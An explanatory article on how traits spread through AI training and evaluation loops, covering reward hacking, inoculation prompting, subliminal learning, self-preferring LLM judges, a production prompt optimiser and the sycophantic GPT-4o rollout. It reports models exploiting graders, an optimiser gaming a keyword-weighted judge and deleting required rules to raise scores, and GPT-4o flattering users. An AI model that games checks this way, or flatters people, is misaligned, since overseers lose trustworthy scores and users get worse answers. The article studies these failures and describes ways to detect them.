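On this account, a trait learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should mostly have stayed there, and in relative terms it did. In the experiment, the rate under the persona prompts was about 160 times the rate elsewhere, compared with 78 times in ChatGPT. But nearly all of ChatGPT's responses came from outside the Nerdy personality, so even a low rate among them produced a third of all goblin mentions.

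The order of training matters too. Zhao and colleagues first trained some models on goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained them under the persona prompts. After the first stage alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. Adding the persona stage raised this to 68.0%, although persona training alone had produced only 0.4% in a fresh model. Once a trait is part of the default, further training under a persona can strengthen it under other prompts too. This is one way the fine-tuning step in OpenAI's loop could have made the Nerdy reward more damaging in the next model.

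In their tests, behaviour learned under one prompt through reinforcement learning also carried over strongly to another. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the grader that let the model pass by supplying its own empty test. Exploiting such a flaw is called *reward hacking*. After training under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, the model used the exploit in 49.8% of answers, and in 53.6% when the prompt told it not to hack.

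Their remedy penalises the model during training if its answers under the default prompt drift from the original model's. In the programming test, this cut hacking to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, while accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. In the goblin test with the "helpful assistant" prompt, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the model still mentioned goblins under the training prompt. That is roughly what OpenAI would have wanted from an optional personality. The tests used small models with fixed system prompts, and the method may work less well in a large model trained in many stages.

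### Inoculation prompting

Naming a trait in the training prompt can also keep the model from showing it once that prompt is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

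They also tried it on a more serious problem. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become broadly malicious, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A placebo prompt with similar wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect.

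Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures it with the following score:

A = log p(y | x, with the instruction) − log p(y | x, without it)

The score is high when the instruction makes the training output y much more likely, which leaves less for training to do.

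Suppose that 60% of the training answers mention goblins and that the model mentions them in 1% of its answers before training. To match the training answers, training has to raise the odds of a mention from 1/99 to 1.5, a factor of about 150. If the training prompts include an instruction that already brings the model to 50%, the odds only have to rise from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. If the whole increase carried over to answers without the instruction, a model trained without it would mention goblins in 60% of those answers, and a model trained with it would mention them in about 1.5%.

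The Nerdy prompt was also present during OpenAI's reward training, but goblin mentions still spread beyond it. One likely reason is that the prompt told the model to be playful without telling it to mention goblins, so it accounted for little of the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that inoculation works better when the prompt elicits the unwanted trait more strongly. Repeating the Nerdy training with goblins named in the prompt would test this explanation.

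The type of training probably matters as well. Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed target, such as the 60% above, and a prompt can bring the model most of the way to it in advance. A reward has no fixed target, so if goblins earn extra points, training can keep making them more common, however common the prompt had already made them.

Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, using a prompt that described the exploit and encouraged its use. Under the other prompts, the model still hacked in 23% to 45% of answers, compared with 42% to 55% after ordinary training. The results varied a lot between runs, and the model lost most of its gain in accuracy.

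Reusing outputs can also undo the protection that inoculation provides. A team could train a personality using a well-chosen inoculation prompt that explains the trait, then lose the benefit by fine-tuning its next model on the same outputs without the prompt, as in context distillation.

Inoculation doesn't erase the trait, and Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other system prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a related method, whose training prompts described a specially marked environment. On one set of tests, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and between 0.38 and 0.51 with prompts that mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. Negated versions of the training prompt also often triggered the bad behaviour.

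A developer also cannot find every trigger by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were best at reviving a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted revival less well. This is a correlation in one family of models, across two behaviours, but it suggests that a model inoculated against mentioning goblins might still do so when someone asks for a whimsical bedtime story.

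### Filtering out the visible trait

The obvious way to break the fine-tuning loop is to remove outputs that contain the trait, as OpenAI did. The filter doesn't need to be perfect. In the earlier example, catching just over a sixth of the outputs with the verbal tic would have stopped the tic from growing.

However, a word filter catches only the words on its list. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, and adding "frog" would have removed mostly legitimate text. Filtering also leaves in place the playful style that came with the goblins.

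Filtering can fail even when it removes every bad answer. Azarbal and two colleagues report an example in a 2025 post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model solve programming problems with extra context in its prompt, kept only the honest solutions, and trained the model on them without that context. The model became more likely to hack its tests. The reasoning written with the honest solutions may help explain why, since half of it mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Someone reading the reasoning could have noticed this, but a filter that judged only the final solutions would have missed it.

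### Subliminal learning

In the most extreme cases, a trait passes through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. They later published the work in *Nature*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design, which they largely followed in their own tests:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
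2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

One experiment used context distillation on a task unrelated to the prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. When the teacher was prompted to love wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best training setting, and to 20.8% at the setting Cloud and colleagues had used.

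The effect depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under the usual Qwen prompt. A developer who tested it only under the usual prompt would have found nothing wrong.

Subliminal learning appears to occur under full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, as well as under LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA because the effect disappeared in their tests of full fine-tuning. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports the effect for every size of LoRA and for full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing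 Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it under full fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. They also gave a mathematical reason why the starting point should matter. Under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights, even when the outputs are about something else.

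Other tests with different base models also found no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured dogs chose dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen model trained on a more capable copy's answers to general instructions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in the best case, while a control trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%. In a similar test with a Nemotron student and a Qwen teacher, the student scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%.

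Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained many students with different settings and looked at those that developed a stronger preference than any control. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base model therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

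Their study also shows why a filter can miss the trait. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. No individual list contained anything suspicious, because the preference lay in the frequencies across the whole dataset.

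Rewriting the data doesn't reliably prevent a trait from transferring. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models often acquired the trait from paraphrased data too. A modified training procedure reduced the transfer and preserved much of the intended learning. Tan and colleagues also saw early signs that inoculation prompts help.

A company that trains its next model on its last model's outputs may well start both from the same base model, which is the riskiest case. There is no evidence that the goblin references spread through hidden patterns in the data, and the presence of the word itself is probably enough to explain them. But finding no mention of "goblin" in the filtered data doesn't prove that the data is harmless. A better check is to train a small copy of the model on that data and count how often it mentions goblins under several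 different prompts.

### Model collapse is a different problem

Reused outputs can also cause *model collapse*, a loss of variety that occurs when models repeatedly train on text from earlier models. What happened at OpenAI was different, because collapse tends to make rare things rarer, and "goblin" was a rare word that became more common.

Collapse can happen without a reward or a preference, because each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's outputs. If a rare word is missing from that sample, the next model may never produce it.

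Suppose each generation of a model learns from 100 outputs of the previous one and reproduces exactly the mixture it saw. Let variety be the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. On average, each generation multiplies variety by 1 − 1/100, so it halves after 69 generations. With a million outputs per generation, the same loss would take almost 700,000 generations. Real models can lose variety much faster, for example because developers keep only the highest-scoring outputs or sample at a low temperature.

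Keeping the original human-written data and adding to it prevents most of the chance loss. Suppose the developers start with 100 human-written texts, add 100 model outputs each generation and throw nothing away. When the pool reaches k batches of 100, the latest batch multiplies variety by

1 − 1/(100k²)

These losses shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 0.65%, however many generations follow. The human-written texts become a smaller share of the pool, but each new batch also changes the pool less.

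Accumulating data also slows the spread of a favoured trait. The verbal tic that reached 49% after 25 rounds when each round's data replaced the last would make up only about 1.7% of an accumulated pool. It would still be rising, and this calculation assumes the tic spreads only through the data. OpenAI's Nerdy reward acted on the model directly during reinforcement learning, so a large store of old human writing would not have stopped the model from producing new mentions of goblins.

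## Checks inside the loop that let failures through

OpenAI's models came to mention goblins more often, partly because a reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned them. Most loops contain a similar check, such as an LLM judge, a set of test cases or a poll of users, and developers rely on it to keep bad changes out. If the check is biased, it can let a bad change through and then help it spread.

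### The argument from consistent error

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The check makes consistent errors, so it scores outputs with some unwanted trait higher than they deserve.
2. The loop keeps whatever scores highest.
3. Therefore the loop moves towards the unwanted trait.

The first premise is about errors that correlate with a trait of the output, such as extra marks for length. A judge that adds one point to every score is always wrong, but the ranking doesn't change, so the loop selects the same outputs. Random errors, like those behind the winner's curse, don't push the loop in any particular direction.

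A natural reply is that errors average out over enough test cases. Random errors do, but a preference for long answers is still there in the average of ten thousand cases. Removing the random errors even makes the loop follow the consistent ones more closely. Suppose a loop picks the best of 20 candidates by this score:

score = quality + 0.2 × length + luck

Length is measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, so a candidate one standard deviation longer than average gets an extra 0.2 points. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected extra length is

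1.87 × 0.2 / (standard deviation of the score)

where 1.87 is the expected lead of the best of 20, as in the earlier example of the 20 prompts.

| | Spread of quality | Spread of luck | Winner's extra quality | Winner's extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 1 | 1 | 1.31 points | 0.26 |
| Long test | 1 | 0.1 | 1.82 points | 0.36 |
| Long test, candidates of similar quality | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 points | 1.25 |

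The longer test picks candidates that are better but also longer. The last row describes a loop that has already made the easy improvements. Its candidates hardly differ in quality, so the same small preference for length now decides many of the contests, and length grows almost five times as fast as in the first row.

The argument doesn't show that a loop with a biased check makes its outputs worse overall. In the first two rows the loop mostly improves quality, and a slightly biased judge may be well worth using for a few rounds. The second premise fails if something else, such as a word limit or a human reviewer, can rule out a high-scoring candidate. The calculation also assumes that the judge stays fixed, but judges can change over time.

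### When the writer grades its own work

In *self-refinement*, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it in response. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this loop with six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini. These models are now outdated, but the study clearly shows what happens when a model judges its own answers. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

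They measured how far the models overrated their own work with two statistics. The first is the average error:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for its own output i, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the expected value of that score, and θᵢ is the output's true quality, as measured by a person or a trusted metric. A positive bias means the model overrates its own outputs.

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. If a model overrates one answer by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 point each, its bias is zero. The second statistic, *distance skewness*, picks this up. With xᵢ as the error on output i, and sums over all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself, it is

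dSkew = 1 − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ|

Distance skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when every error is the same size in the same direction. For the four answers above, the sums are 24 and 36, so the distance skewness is 1/3.

In the main test, models translated from languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, into English. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. To check the models' scores, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba examples for each of three models, before any revision and after ten rounds.

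| | Human score, before and after | Model's own score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 |

GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, and its distance skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692. Its translations were no better after ten rounds, but GPT-4 scored them as nearly perfect.

One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. This got the animal, the number and the direction of the change wrong, and GPT-4 and the human marker both scored it −11. In the first revision, the rats became "healthy" and "he added" became "he clarified". The human score fell to −12, and GPT-4's rose to −10. In the second revision, the rats were "non-diabetic" and the speaker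 "elaborated". The human marker scored it −11 again, while GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0.

Some of the rise in bias would happen even if GPT-4's marking errors were random, because selecting translations by their marks favours those marked too high by chance (the winner's curse). Marking the final translations again in fresh calls would show how much of the rise was due to luck.

But luck can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 already overrated its translations by 8 points before the loop had selected anything. In another test, Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals, but every model's bias rose when it scored its own paraphrases. The models didn't choose among versions in this test, so the rise points to a consistent preference for their own style.

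The loop did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by a separate metric, and those qualities may have been what the models were rewarding. It also helped where mistakes were easy to spot. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing about 30 given words, the share of texts that included all of them rose from around 2% to 20% by about the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose faster.

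GPT-4 could also correct its translation about the mice when a better check located the errors. Xu and colleagues replaced its self-criticism with feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program reported only the location, type and severity of each error. After two revisions, GPT-4 wrote that the four-month-old mice "were diabetic", and the human score was −1. Few real loops have a correct answer to compare with, so this result shows what an accurate check can do more than how to get one.

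### Judges that prefer their own answers

Later research has looked for the same bias in newer models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) both warn that the simplest way of measuring it, comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives others, mixes bias with quality. A judge may rank its own answers first because they are the best.

One way round this is to compare different judges' opinions of the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer they calculated

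D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

On average, each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The mean gap was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published win rates, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

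The size of D is a poor guide to which judge is most biased, because D can't be large for a judge whose own answers are good. Claude Opus 5 had a D of only 0.97, but the other judges placed its answers at about 2.0, so its D could not have been higher than about 1.0.

Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judges were closest to expert opinion. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers accurately. The eight judges gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, while accurate rankings would average 4.5, the mean of the ranks from 1 to 8.

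Two obvious remedies hardly changed the result. Without the scoring rubric, the gap was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. On another 200, showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning, which remain when the names are hidden. The effect was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

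More objective criteria don't remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They took the cases where an answer failed a criterion and counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. If O(J, G) is the rate at which judge J wrongly passes the failures of model G, the measure of self-preference is

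R = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over models G from other families)

A value of 1 means no self-preference. On a set of programming problems, eight of the twelve judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. A judge can score 20 with few errors, for example by wrongly passing 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. One possible explanation for a high score is that the model is biased towards its own code. Another is that it misunderstands a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it. In either case, the mistake gets through the loop.

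Not every judge favours its own answers. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On a medical benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, so it was stricter with its own answers, although the reference there was a vote among five judges rather than a program. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90%. The argument's first premise therefore holds for only some judges and traits, so a team has to measure its own judge to find out whether it applies. A judge that underrates its own answers is also consistently wrong, and would push a loop away from the judge's own habits.

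A vote among judges from five different model families reduced self-preference bias on IFEval but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Pombal and colleagues found that the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. They also found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against a list.

### When the judge is related to the training data

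A judge can favour a model it has never seen if that model learned from the judge's own outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. It can arise when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, when one was built from the other, or when they belong to the same family.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the copies. To measure leakage, a judge's bias towards copies trained on its own answers, the researchers compared each copy's win rate under that judge with its average win rate under both judges in the pair. If a copy wins 60% of contests under the judge whose answers it was trained on and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is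 10/50, or 20%. The final score is the average of the two copies' excesses.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen-2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in two of the pairs and almost absent in the third. It may depend on how much the two teacher models differ in style, since a judge can hardly favour its own student model if both students write alike. The models are old, and it is hard to say from only three pairs how common the problem is. Li and colleagues also found that leakage increased with the share of training data from the related model.

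In the loops described in the previous section, a company trains its next model on its last model's outputs. If a model from the same family also does the grading, the new model can learn a habit from those outputs, and the grader can then score that habit as an improvement.

### A production loop that rewarded its own mistakes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) is Vansh Wahi's field report on several months of running prompt optimisers in production. Most of the work was checking contracts and legal compliance, with one set of tests on code quality. The report describes eleven ways the scoring went wrong.

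In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text in the wrong format. The program that read the ratings had a few lines of error handling that silently entered a 3 whenever it couldn't read one, and nobody had thought of those lines as part of the score. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a 3 for everything was closer to the experts' ratings on average. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted the prompt without a rubric.

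In another case, the answer key was wrong. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever it couldn't find a particular string, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement was labelled compliant even though it lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to fix the supposed failure, so one wrong label raised the agent's score while making it worse at its job.

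The optimiser also found a weakness on its own. One judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with standard phrases full of those words. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding problems in contracts. Some agents got perfect scores without doing the task.

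Wahi concludes that optimisation follows an evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out. These cases are good evidence that this can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, because the report collects failures its author noticed while doing other work. On the largest set of tests, a complete optimisation run triggered none of the safeguards.

### Why a better rubric didn't help

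Wahi's judge of code quality was consistently too lenient. For robustness, it gave 4 out of 5 to a service that kept allocating memory and never released it, while an expert gave 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to look more carefully wouldn't fix the second mistake, because it had seen the code and misjudged it.

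Over six rounds, the team changed the judge's prompt and measured how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating for 54 code directories. The number of matches can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
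| Maximum scores for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it left the rubric's wording alone. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge's reasons can help determine the score, rather than just justify it, only if they come first.

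This is a sensible explanation and an easy change to try, but the evidence is weak. The result improved by three directories over the original rubric and by five over the previous round. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the gain is probably more than noise, though each figure comes from a single run. Experts had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match those experts had rated the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement with another model. An earlier prompt had reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set.

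### Safeguards that the judge can't overrule

Wahi's answer is to keep the LLM judge but take away its final say. A proposed edit to a prompt has to pass mechanical checks before the judge sees it. They limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to use tools, and confirm that the prompt still works and still asks for the right output format. If an edit fails one of these, the judge can't rescue it. If the judge approves the edit too, the system applies it, reruns the tests, and keeps the edit only if

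new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

The loop also has a held-out set, fixed at the start, and includes planted cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea for these cases came from a faulty test that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. An agent that reads the contract properly will fail that test, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate.

In about fifty rounds of optimisation, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes:

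- Six lowered the pass rate after the judge had approved them. One took it from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three told the agent to use tools.
- Two added too many examples.
- One was the placeholder rubric.
- One passed a case that should have been impossible.

The six reversals are the strongest evidence for the design, because they show that the judge approved edits that did measurable harm. The total of 13 is less impressive than it looks. The report says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder, after the loop had promoted it. The two edits with too many examples seem to have followed the optimiser's rules, which allowed three examples, while the mechanical check allowed only one.

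Some of the failures above would probably have got past every safeguard, though there is no count of the bad edits that did. Deleting the tax rules raised the pass rate, so the deletion would have passed the final test. Held-out cases wouldn't have helped if their labels had passed through the same faulty program. The keyword phrases also raised the score used to test them.

The acceptance rule keeps any edit that makes no measurable difference, so it can let harmful edits through. Suppose an edit breaks 3% of real inputs and the test has 17 cases, as several of Wahi's tests did. There is about a 60% chance (0.97 to the power of 17) that the edit affects none of the 17 cases and the loop keeps it. A series of such edits could do a lot of damage without lowering the pass rate at any step.

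Wahi defends only one result as evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases. On the set of 100, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a rerun can change the result by one case.

The report has other limits, most of which it states. It has a single author, all the models came from one family, and the systems are private, so nobody else can rerun the tests. Its advice is still easy to defend, because the mechanical checks take almost no compute. In the one run with complete token counts, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote edits and judged them used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

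### The release of a sycophantic GPT-4o

People can also overrule the right check. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term user feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the GPT‑4o update went through.

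The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but didn't measure it in any of the evaluations it used to approve releases. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

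OpenAI sided with the users and launched an update that had good metrics, even though its testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong with it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Those ratings were also among the results that the A/B test counted, and a model trained to earn approval would do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions didn't come from the ratings, so the testers could notice problems that the A/B results didn't show.

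Hindsight may make the testers look better than they deserve. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out fine, and a company that stopped for every such feeling might never release anything. OpenAI also calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed only the new reward.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. A second check could then stop a launch, which is where the argument's second premise can fail.

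### A length limit that passed its tests

Checks can also miss a failure because they don't measure it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic had found that a new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much. Among other fixes, it added a system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

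The line went through several weeks of internal testing without lowering any score, and Anthropic released it on 16 April. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse, mostly because of two unrelated changes from March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the length limit reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

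This could happen if the original tests left out the tasks on which brevity did harm, even if they didn't favour short answers. The 3% drop could be due to chance, because a team that removes many lines and runs many evaluations will find a few drops that way, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of the test or the usual variation between runs. But both models showed a drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

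Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a longer trial and a gradual release, which gives users a chance to notice problems the tests missed.

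## Measuring a directional shift in outputs

A release test usually checks whether a score has fallen, so a change that makes answers steadily longer or more flattering can pass. To find it, a team has to compare the outputs themselves with those of an early version. A small team can do this with a few hundred saved requests and some basic statistics, though detecting rare behaviours takes far more data.

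### Setting up the comparison

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of inputs with stored outputs from an early version.

1. Choose at least 100 requests that represent what users ask for, and freeze them. Treat them as a held-out set, and never paste them into a prompt as examples.
2. Save the first version in full: the prompt, any stored context, the model ID and the sampling settings.
3. Run it on every request and store the outputs.
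4. Run every later version on the same requests with the same settings.
5. Measure each trait separately and compare the versions request by request.

Before comparing two versions, the team should compare the first version with itself. Kaplan (2026) calls this a *null test* in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tested whether fine-tuning made two open models more self-interested, less willing to accept oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests. Each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A team that gets a much higher rate of false alarms has a fault in its set-up.

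Rerunning the old version alongside the new one is worthwhile for as long as the provider offers it. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and comparing new outputs with stored old ones would make that variation look like a shift.

The measured shift can also depend on whether the model reasons step by step. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. The first model turned down extra resources or power 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, which is within the noise, but the gap was 30.4 points with reasoning off. If some users get a model with reasoning off, the anchor set needs to be run in that setting.

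### Testing one change

For each request, subtract the old version's value from the new version's. If d̄ is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of requests, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The denominator, s / √n, is the standard error. With 100 requests, t would fall beyond about ±2 less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

Pairing helps because requests differ so much. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words across 100 requests, but the difference between two versions on the same request has a standard deviation of only 60. The standard error of the average difference is 6 words with pairing, but about 21 words if the team ignores the pairs and compares the two averages. A 15-word increase therefore gives a t of 2.5 with pairing and 0.7 without it.

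For a yes-or-no trait, such as whether an answer contains an apology, the statistic uses only the requests where the versions differ. If 18 answers gained an apology and 6 lost one, the statistic is (18 − 6) / √(18 + 6), or about 2.4.

In both tests, n is the number of requests rather than outputs, because outputs for the same request tend to resemble each other. Kaplan asked 30 questions on self-interest in six wordings each and counted them as 30 pieces of evidence instead of 180.

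The outputs may have changed even if the result isn't significant. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, or 17 words in this example, and detecting a change half that size takes four times as many requests. Kaplan also reports how large the change could still be, using the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the measured change were 1 word, that range would be about ±11 words.

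### A trend that no single step reveals

A loop can therefore add a few words per version indefinitely while every version passes. Here are invented results for six versions, with the same 100 requests and the same 6-word standard error for each step.

| Version | Average length | Change from previous version | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 words | | |
| 1 | 204 | +4 | 0.7 |
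| 2 | 209 | +5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 211 | +2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 217 | +6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 220 | +3 | 0.5 |

None of the five steps is close to significant. To test the trend, the team fits a straight line to each request's answer length across the six versions. If y is the length and v the version number, with an average of v̄, the slope for one request is

b = Σ (v − v̄) × y / Σ (v − v̄)²

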